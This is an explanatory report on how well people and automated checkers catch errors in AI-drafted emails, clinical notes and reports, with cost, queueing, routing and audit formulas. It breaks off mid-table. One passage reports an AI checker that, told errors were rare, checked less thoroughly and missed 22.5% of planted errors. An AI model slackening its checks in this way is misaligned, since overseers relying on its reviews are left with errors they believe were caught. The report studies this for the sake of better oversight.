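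Clinicians in real pilots have been less accepting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that they used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analysed 713 edits to AI-drafted notes at a Californian medical centre. Of these, 40% concerned tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and about 7% language and style. These clinicians were clearly checking the substance as well as the wording. But a sample of edits, like a correction log, doesn't show what share of errors the clinicians caught.

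### Omissions

To find a missing fact, a reviewer has to read the source, work out what the draft should contain and look for each item. This can take far more reading than checking the facts the draft includes. In one set of hospital records used in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the source averaged 359 sentences and the AI summary about 36. A clinician can check the summary's accuracy by looking up each of its 36 sentences, but has to consider all 359 in the source to be sure that nothing important is missing.

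Omissions are also common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors made by AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. *For the record*, a review by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites findings that 3.45% of source sentences were wrongly left out and 1.47% of note sentences were invented. However, 16.7% of the omissions could have caused major harm, compared with 44% of the inventions.

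There is less evidence that people find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In Bedi and colleagues' preliminary study of 75 reviews, unaided clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries. When software flagged passages that the summary might have missed, the clinicians' own detection rate rose to 60.3%. The unaided rate is poor for medically important content, but it is higher than the physicians in Biro's simulation achieved for any type of error. Fox and colleagues point out that those physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A patient's message is short, and the physician has to read it anyway to judge the reply, so the length of the source may matter more than the type of error.

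AI systems used as checkers have a much clearer weakness in spotting missing information. Fox and colleagues took AI-checked clinical notes, made a flawed copy of each by adding, altering or removing one fact, and asked AI checkers to score both versions. Eight checker designs scored the flawed copy lower 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would have achieved 50%. In Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, current AI models and two commercial tools looked for 100 errors planted in psychology papers. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

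AI checkers face the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms as people do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model from 2024, on answer keys with entries wrongly added or removed. The two smaller versions caught 71% and 86% of the wrong additions, but only 10% and 15% of the removals. The largest caught 38% of the removals, but proposed more than five unneeded additions for every correct key. In Fox and colleagues' tests, it helped to have the AI list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of their two methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, and 6% of the notes without one.

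For a business, this means that an automated check and a human reviewer may fail on the same drafts.

### Checking work that people wrote

Human-written work also contains many errors. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a good short note may leave things out on purpose. O'Kane and colleagues report that in direct comparisons AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, but more likely to invent it or add irrelevant detail.

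How well people catch errors in human work varies widely. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into papers under review. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

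The flaws in the papers were probably harder to find than a swapped left and right. The radiologists were also taking an error-detection test, while a peer reviewer has to judge whether a paper is new and important as well as look for errors, and doesn't expect deliberate ones. An email reviewer is in between, because they are supposed to look for errors but don't much expect to find one in any given draft.

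Review has also worked well on machine output. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of clinical notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may have been unusually easy to find. Speech recognition often turns a misheard word into something that makes no sense in context, while a language model's mistakes usually fit the surrounding text.

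Few experiments compare how reviewers handle the same mistake in AI work and human work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports one that did, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student exercise marked 5 out of 10, and the researchers randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. The correct mark was always either 8 or 2, which teachers could work out from a list showing which answers were right.

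When a mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had set the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. With statistical controls, this difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When 5 was too generous, it made no clear difference whether the mark was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. Teachers deferred more to the harsh AI mark even though they rated the AI less favourably as a grader, possibly because they mistook a machine's strictness for rigour. If reviewers elsewhere react the same way, they would be slower to question an AI draft that wrongly refuses a refund than one that wrongly grants it. But most of the remaining error was there under both labels, so people have trouble correcting a colleague's mistakes too.

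### Rare errors

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with people searching images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that these people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the effect in airport security staff and in drivers watching for hazards.

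Experts doing their normal work also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, keeping cancer at about 1% of cases. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during routine screening.

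The two settings differed in stakes as well as prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory readings would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic, yet they missed more there. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though this difference was not statistically significant. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports the same pattern in baggage-search experiments. When threats are rare, people find fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms, which in signal detection terms means they have raised their threshold.

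Up to a point, this is sensible. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd in a draft, such as an unusual discount, and that this oddity is k times as common in faulty drafts as in correct ones. The odds that the draft is faulty are then:

odds of a fault = k × p / (1 − p)

If 4% of drafts are faulty, an oddity has to be 24 times as common in faulty drafts as in sound ones before a draft that contains it is as likely to be faulty as not. If 0.5% are faulty, it has to be 199 times as common. A reviewer who objects only when a draft is probably wrong should therefore require about eight times as much evidence before objecting to the better model's drafts. But the reviewer shouldn't wait for even odds when missing an error is much worse than having to look into a draft. If it is ten times as bad, the reviewer should look into the draft once the odds of a fault reach one to ten.

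No published experiment seems to have varied the share of faulty AI-written drafts and measured how many errors people miss. In the closest test, reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-drafted financial briefs against company accounts. When told that errors were rare, it checked less and missed 22.5% of them, compared with none otherwise. *Counting the Bandages* warns that this isn't direct evidence about people. But the result suggests that the effect can occur without fatigue or boredom, because a checker that tries to save effort will look less carefully when it expects fewer errors.

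The effect might be weaker for text than for images. A radiologist has to search a whole image for a tumour that could be anywhere, while a billing specialist can go straight to the fee in an email and compare it with the contract. If he does this for every email, it matters little how rare wrong fees are, but he may stop after weeks in which the fee was always right. Errors with no fixed place in a draft, such as an omission or an inappropriate promise, are more like tumours, because the reviewer has to search the whole draft for them.

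Laboratory attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain probably came from people being more willing to report a target. Businesses can apply the same idea by planting errors in the review queue, but they should count how often reviewers change correct work as well as how many errors they catch.

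### Attention over time

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as a person keeps watching for something. Unlike the prevalence effect, it depends on how long someone has been at the task and not only on how often a target appears. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited for plant operators comes from research of this kind. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that those experiments used brief signals, which people missed if their attention lapsed for a moment. A mammogram or a draft email, by contrast, stays in view until the reviewer moves on.

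Reviewers can look at a draft without taking it in. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If this also holds for reviewing text, giving reviewers more time per draft won't help much unless something also brings their attention back.

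There is little direct evidence on whether people reviewing AI output become less attentive during a session. In a study by Beck and colleagues, workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. But everyone saw the same three tables first, and people speed up as they learn a task, so the faster pace may not mean they were paying less attention. Biro and colleagues suggested that a long run of mostly good drafts may have dulled their physicians' vigilance. That could be true, but 18 messages is a short session, and a test would have to compare how often reviewers catch errors placed early and late.

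The best longer-term data come from software development. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects between January and July 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

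This could reflect either growing complacency or better code, and coding agents did improve during those months. Reviewers may also have learned which submissions were worth their time. Their written comments did not become less specific or less constructive, and even late in the period they approved well under half of the time, so they were not approving work automatically. Without a count of the defects they let through, nobody can tell whether their detection rate fell.

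### When drafts improve and detection falls

A drafting model even better than the one in the earlier example might cut p from 4% to 0.5%. Suppose d again falls from 60% to 30%.

| Per 10,000 emails | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 400 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 240 | 15 |
| Escaped errors | 160 | 35 |
| Chance that a faulty draft gets through | 40% | 70% |
| Drafts reviewed for each error caught | 42 | 667 |

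Customers receive 35 faulty emails instead of 160, even though any given faulty draft is now more likely to reach them. Halving d is a pessimistic assumption. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, making targets ten times rarer, from 10% to 1%, lowered detection only from 84% to 70%. No fall in vigilance could cancel out the improvement here. With the earlier model, 1.6% of emails still contained errors after review, so any model with an error rate below that is better for customers even if its reviewers catch nothing.

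However, the case for reviewing every draft becomes weaker. Reviewers now prevent 15 errors a month instead of 240, for about the same amount of reading. They can also do net harm more easily. With the earlier model, they would have had to introduce mistakes into 2.5% of the correct drafts to add as many errors as they removed. With the better model, they would have to spoil only 0.15%, or about one in 660. If they spoiled 1%, as in the earlier example, they would add about 100 errors while removing 15, and the company would send out fewer faulty emails without review. Reviewers who object less often will probably spoil fewer drafts too, and a clumsy rewording matters less than a wrong fee. But a company can't assume that review improves its work without measuring how often reviewers catch errors and how often they introduce them.

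The detection rate could also fall even if reviewers stay just as attentive. Suppose half of the earlier model's errors were wrong digits and half were misapplied rules, and reviewers caught 82% of the wrong digits and 31% of the misapplied rules, as Beck and colleagues' workers did. They would catch about 57% of the errors overall. If a better model never got a digit wrong but still misapplied rules, they would catch only 31%, because only the errors that are harder to catch would remain.

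It is unclear whether better models change the mix of errors. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 chatbot conversations, then replaced the original 2024-era answers with ones from three newer models. The newer models failed much less often, but the mix of failure types looked about the same.

Customers won't reliably report the errors that reviewers miss. In 79% of the original failures that Potts and Sudhof identified, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The same was true of most of the newer models' failures. Some of those users may have noticed the failure and said nothing.

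## Deciding what to review, and how much reviewers can handle

Checking the hypothetical company's 10,000 emails a month would take about 667 hours at four minutes a draft. A full-time reviewer works about 160 hours a month, so the company needs just over four reviewers. That leaves no time for holidays, meetings or a case that takes half an hour.

Suppose the company employs five reviewers, who together can check at most 12,000 drafts a month. The table shows what happens as volume grows, using a standard queueing model in which emails arrive at random during working hours and review times vary around an average of four minutes.

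| Drafts a month | Share of reviewers' time needed | Average wait for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83% | 3 minutes |
| 11,400 | 95% | 14 minutes |
| 11,880 | 99% | 78 minutes |
| 15,000 | 125% | Keeps rising, as the backlog grows by 3,000 drafts a month |

Waits lengthen sharply near full capacity because reviewers no longer have quiet spells in which to catch up. Beyond full capacity, they can keep up only by working faster, averaging 3.2 minutes a draft to clear 15,000 drafts or 2.4 minutes to clear 20,000. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that reviewers would then miss more errors, since participants under time pressure were much less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. A manager may still mistake the faster pace for an improvement, because a falling detection rate can't be seen the way a backlog can.

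Overload may also change who reviews the work. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, the junior colleagues who replace them may trust AI content more and sign it off faster. The queue would then shrink even though the quality of review had fallen.

### What checking costs in practice

The best measurements of reviewers' time come from American hospitals, where AI systems draft replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed computer logs from 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff started from the draft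 19.4% of the time when they saw one. Their median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without.

Staff passed over about four drafts for each one they used, so spending six seconds on each unused draft would cancel the 24-second saving. One way to reduce that lost time is to stop drafting replies to messages that don't need a reply. The drafts may also not be the cause of the saving, because staff chose when to use one and may have done so for easier messages.

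Other hospital studies also don't show that AI drafts reliably save time. At UC San Diego Health, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found that 122 physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Most of the live pilots used GPT-4, so drafts from current models may need less work.

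In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a larger analysis from Dartmouth College, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much clinicians would edit AI-drafted replies instead of timing the edits. They collected 146,000 patient messages with clinicians' replies and used nearly all of them to train models. For the test messages, an AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. The best drafts would have cut editing by 25–26%. The top commercial result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, is based on 100 partly synthetic messages.

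Even when the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it cut editing by only 24%, so many of the remaining edits to AI drafts may reflect differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the AI. Some gaps were more serious. Without special instructions or training, the models asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, but the physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer has to think through the case from the beginning to make an edit like that, so the draft saves only typing.

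Dartmouth's article says that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing their own messages, but the study did not measure time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. He also reports that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

Business reports may take more fixing than emails. In *Human, AI, or both?* (Khajehpour and Pina, 2026), 11 groups of management students prepared slides comparing two countries' economies. They first made the slides by hand, then had ChatGPT (GPT-5 with Deep Research) produce the same slides, and finally corrected ChatGPT's version. Producing the AI version took about 40% less time than working by hand, but correcting it used up the saving. Both methods took about 214 person-minutes on average.

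Groups varied widely around the average. Of the ten with complete records, six finished sooner with AI and four took longer. With AI, one group needed 75 minutes instead of 270, and another needed 415 instead of 175. The totals probably understate how long the work takes with AI, because they leave out the time that some students spent assessing its slides, and those who corrected the slides had already done the task themselves.

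### Verification burden and workslop

People who check AI output carry what researchers call a *verification burden*. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, describes this as the mental effort of regaining authority over work that a person has partly delegated but is still responsible for. She points out that a writer usually knows when a piece is done, but "when to stop verification is less obvious." A reviewer who has found no mistakes after four minutes cannot tell whether the draft is sound or they missed a mistake in a paragraph they skimmed.

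Six of the ten student groups saved time, so the measurements don't support Wilkins's broad conclusion that AI is more trouble at work than it is worth. In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, published by Arab News, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues more narrowly that AI speeds up work when errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test, but that checking can outweigh the benefit when it is hard to tell whether the output is correct. His example is a trial in which AI tools made experienced software developers about 19% slower on their own projects. Coding tools have improved a great deal since that trial, but Frey's distinction still helps in choosing where to use AI drafts. For example, a payment date takes seconds to check, while a market forecast may take as long to check as to write.

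Tate and Yang define *workslop* as work that looks professional but is of uncertain quality. Somebody else then has to check it. In an invented example, a junior consultant uses AI to write a 30-page report in one hour instead of four, and a partner spends five hours finding out which figures are real. The consultant's timesheet shows three hours saved. For this reason, *AI Debt* argues that organisations should measure AI's effects across a whole workflow, not by one user's time savings. Workslop is probably common. In a global survey that Lockey and Gillespie (2025) describe in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

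### When a review is worth its cost

A company that can't review everything well has to choose. Let L be the loss from an escaped error and c the cost of reviewing one draft. With error rate p and detection rate d, a review prevents an average loss of p × d × L. It is worth doing when:

p × d × L > c

If reviewers' time costs $45 an hour, a four-minute review costs $3. With L at $200 and d at 60%, review saves money when p is above 3 / (0.6 × 200), or 2.5%. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error, as these invented cases show.

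| Email | Loss from an escaped error | Error rate above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a meter reading | $5 | Never, since even a draft certain to be wrong only breaks even |
| Quotes an exit fee | $200 | 2.5% |
| Tells a customer who relies on medical equipment that the power will go off | $5,000 | 0.1% |

L should include the refund, the time spent on the complaint, any fine, the risk of losing the customer, and harm to the customer that the company never pays for. It should also include rare disasters. If one in a thousand errors that reach customers costs $100,000, those errors alone add $100 to L.

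The threshold also depends on the kind of error. With L at $200 and the detection rates from Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment (82% for wrong digits and 31% for rule errors), the threshold is 1.8% for drafts prone to wrong digits and 4.8% for drafts prone to misapplied rules. It is better to send the latter to someone who knows the rules, which raises d, than to give rule errors less attention.

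The formula so far treats review as harmless to correct drafts. If reviewers spoil a share s of them, and each spoiled draft causes a loss H, review pays when:

p × d × L − (1 − p) × s × H > c

With s at 1% and H also at $200, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 4.1%. The hypothetical company's error rate is 4%, so reviewing every email would narrowly lose money. Each month, it would prevent $48,000 of losses, but cause $19,200 of new losses and cost $30,000 in reviewers' time.

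When reviewers can't handle every draft worth reviewing, the company should start with those where a minute of review prevents the most loss, which aren't always the drafts most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, scored answers by multiplying the risk of error by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about company accounts and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone picked almost as many wrong answers as their method did, but only about 43 of them were fixable from the evidence supplied, compared with 102 under their method.

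The experiment involved no human reviewers, and Park and colleagues themselves assigned fixability and impact scores to each type of error. It also gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer that a reviewer couldn't fix, although a real reviewer can hold such a draft and escalate it. In one run, the method caught nearly all the altered numbers but left every overstated claim unreviewed, because those are hard to fix. A business that copied the method without adjusting it could send customers work with accurate figures but misleading conclusions.

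Each draft added to a nearly full review queue delays the ones behind it, so the threshold for review should rise as the queue grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses the problem of sending cases to experts who already have a backlog.

### Estimating the chance that a draft is wrong

The type of work is the simplest guide to p. A company might find that 0.5% of its drafts about payment dates are faulty, compared with 6% of those about exit fees. Staff can understand and question a routing rule based on type, and the company can adjust L for the customer's circumstances or the money at stake. However, the rule gives every exit-fee draft the same p, even though a draft about a contract with twelve weeks left and a disputed phone call is riskier than most.

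A company can estimate error rates from its past error records if it allows for errors that reviewers missed. If reviewers found faults in 3% of drafts about exit fees and usually catch 60% of faulty drafts, the true rate is about 5%. The records go out of date when the company changes its model or its policies.

To tell apart drafts of the same type, a company needs some signal from the AI system. The idea of having a machine set aside doubtful cases predates language models. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow showed when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to classify one. Under Chow's *reject rule*, it should decline when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of rejecting the case divided by the cost of an error. With the figures above, that threshold is $3 / $200, or 1.5%. The routing formula gives 2.5% because it allows for a reviewer who misses 40% of errors.

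Later researchers developed this into *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains that answering fewer cases makes the system more accurate on those it does answer. *Learning to defer* adds a person who takes the remaining cases. *UCCI* (2026) traces this approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. A system trained this way can account for the person's strengths, so it might keep a case it finds hard if the person would probably do worse.

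These methods work only as well as the confidence score they use. A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Software can also read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it chose, ask a second AI system to judge the draft, or generate the answer several times and check how often the versions agree. If three out of five drafts give a £150 charge for leaving and two give no charge, the email needs a reviewer. But agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If the company's guidance describes the waiver badly, all five drafts may misapply it.

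A useful score needs to be *calibrated*, meaning that drafts with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time, and to *discriminate*, meaning that right drafts tend to score higher than wrong ones. A model that gives every draft 96% when 4% are faulty is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a company choose which drafts to review. A model that gives sound drafts 99% and faulty ones 97% is overconfident about the faulty ones, but a company that knew this could send only the faulty drafts to reviewers and miss none.

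Recent papers agree that companies shouldn't rely on an AI model's confidence without checking it. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes an AI assistant that prepares sales quotes for businesses, notes that the confidence a model states tends to be too high. *UCCI* says that the raw probabilities a model assigns to its words also need correcting. A company can largely fix both calibration problems by comparing scores with the results of drafts that people have checked. *LoMASA* does this by setting its thresholds to meet a target error rate, and a person handles the remaining cases.

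Poor discrimination is harder to fix. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), a paper on routing in car cybersecurity, cites research in which models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only to a limited degree, even when combined with agreement between repeated outputs. Steyvers and colleagues tested older models, whose internal probabilities did better, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

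Even an imperfect confidence score can save a lot of work. Suppose 400 of the company's 10,000 drafts are faulty, and it reviews only the 2,000 with the lowest scores. If the scores of faulty drafts and of correct drafts each follow a bell curve, the results would be as follows.

| Discrimination | Faulty drafts among the 2,000 reviewed | Error rate in the 8,000 not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 80 | 4.0% |
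| 0.6 | 123 | 3.5% |
| 0.77 | 224 | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 324 | 0.9% |

At 0.77, the error rate among unreviewed drafts is below the 2.5% threshold, so reviewing them would cost more than it saves. With the same losses and overcorrection as before, the company gains about $17,300 a month from reviewing the 2,000 drafts, compared with a loss of $1,200 from reviewing everything. About 11% of the drafts in the queue would be faulty instead of 4%, which should also help reviewers, who tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. But customers would receive 266 uncorrected errors a month instead of 160. The company should accept that only if L accurately includes the cost of those errors to customers.

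An experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) supports this kind of routing. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, and some saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When GPT-4o was confident, participants who saw its estimate were less accurate than GPT-4o alone, mainly because they put too much weight on their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the rest, which worked better than leaving everything to the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements made almost no further difference.

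An August 2026 version of the paper estimates the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best policy still sent a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but it was only negligibly better than full automation. The participants were untrained, and judging a true-or-false statement is simpler than reviewing a customer email. Still, the estimate suggests that a routing rule can become outdated within two years, even if the work and the reviewers stay the same.

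### Auditing the drafts that nobody reviews

Once drafts skip review, the company stops learning how many are wrong. Complaints reveal only some of the errors, so the company needs to audit a random sample of unreviewed drafts thoroughly each month.

If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random drafts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that 300 drafts are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an auditor finds no errors in 300 drafts, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n drafts are all clean, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

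This assumes that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only 60% would have to find no errors in about 500 drafts to support the same conclusion. It therefore makes sense to give auditors full access to the customer's records and more time than ordinary reviewers get. Auditing 300 drafts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, less than a tenth of the 533 hours the company saves by leaving 8,000 drafts unreviewed.

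Requiring a sample with no errors is a demanding test. Even if the true rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, the audit will find at least one error 78% of the time. One error in 300 is consistent with any rate up to about 1.6%, so the company should sample more drafts before deciding whether to bring back full review. A pooled sample can also miss a category with a high error rate. If exit-fee emails make up only 2% of unreviewed work, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them, far too few to estimate their error rate.

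The amount of auditing required limits how much high-stakes work can safely skip review. For the email about medical equipment, review is worthwhile at error rates above 0.1%, and showing that the rate is lower would take about 3,000 error-free drafts. A company that sends 50 such emails a month would need five years to reach that number, so it should keep reviewing every one. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies how to automate as much work as possible while keeping errors in released answers under a set limit. It derives how many expert evaluations are enough and the minimum that any method needs.

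### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

If an AI system is more accurate than the person checking it, that person could get better results by always accepting its answer. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) ask why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should then take part at all.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

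| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |

People did better with AI's help, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one study, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. But at identifying birds, the two together scored 90%, beating both people (81%) and the AI (73%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

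The second comparison is a harsh standard for a business, because it assumes someone already knows whether the person or the AI is better. Most of the experiments also involved choosing between set options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text, the person and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. Reviewing a draft involves both kinds of task, since the reviewer decides whether it is sound and may then rewrite it.

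Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically worked through 30 cases in a single session and were never told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues drew on included such feedback. Compared with the better of human and AI alone, the pair scored g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. When people also saw the AI's explanations, the pair scored 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The evidence is tentative, because no study varied feedback experimentally and the positive figures could be due to chance. The reply is also less reassuring for businesses because many reviewers get no such feedback.

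Trials with newer models and trained professionals show a similar gap. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. The figure was 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The doctors rarely over-trusted GPT-5, and only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. More often, they did not adopt its correct suggestions. When GPT-5 was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, the doctor switched to the right answer in only 85 of 178 cases.

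The way people work with the AI can narrow the gap. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with the clinician's and point out where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the AI went second. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract says 90%), which was not significantly better than clinicians working with it in either order. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, on how to treat patients. Physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer, and they still did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

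Professionals can also damage good work. In Khajehpour and Pina's experiment, the average grade was 81 out of 100 for the students' own slides, 85 for the AI's slides and 84 for the AI's slides after students had corrected them. Correction did not help on average because it raised the grade in three groups, including both groups whose AI slides had scored 50, but lowered it in five, three of which had started with 100. One group also judged a correct AI chart to be wrong because its own version contained a mistake. This is weak evidence, since it comes from 11 groups and a single assignment, but it fits the routing formula, in which review helps where drafts are often wrong and does harm where they are nearly always right.

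There are good reasons to keep review despite these results. The medical trials used written cases that contained everything needed for a diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic. At work, a reviewer often knows something the AI doesn't. In the exit-fee case, a more accurate drafting model would have got the £150 right, but without access to the recording it could not have confirmed the promise made by phone.

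Average accuracy also ignores how serious each error is. A reviewer who clumsily rewords ten good emails but stops one wrongful disconnection may lower the average quality of the work and still be worth the wages. A company can test whether review prevents serious errors by sending a random half of one type of draft through review, briefly holding back the other half, and having an expert grade both without knowing which drafts were reviewed. If the reviewed half contains as many serious errors as the other, the reviewers' time is better spent elsewhere.

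## Designing the review step so that people check

What the reviewer sees, and in what order, can raise or lower the detection rate. The earlier example gives a rough value for any improvement. With 400 faulty drafts a month and a loss of $200 for each escaped error, raising detection by ten percentage points stops 40 more errors and saves $8,000. Spread over 10,000 drafts, that is 80 cents each, or about a minute of a reviewer's time at $45 an hour. The gain would disappear if reviewers also spoiled an extra 0.4% of correct drafts.

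### Answering before seeing the draft

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested answers and was right 75% of the time.

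In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the three forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
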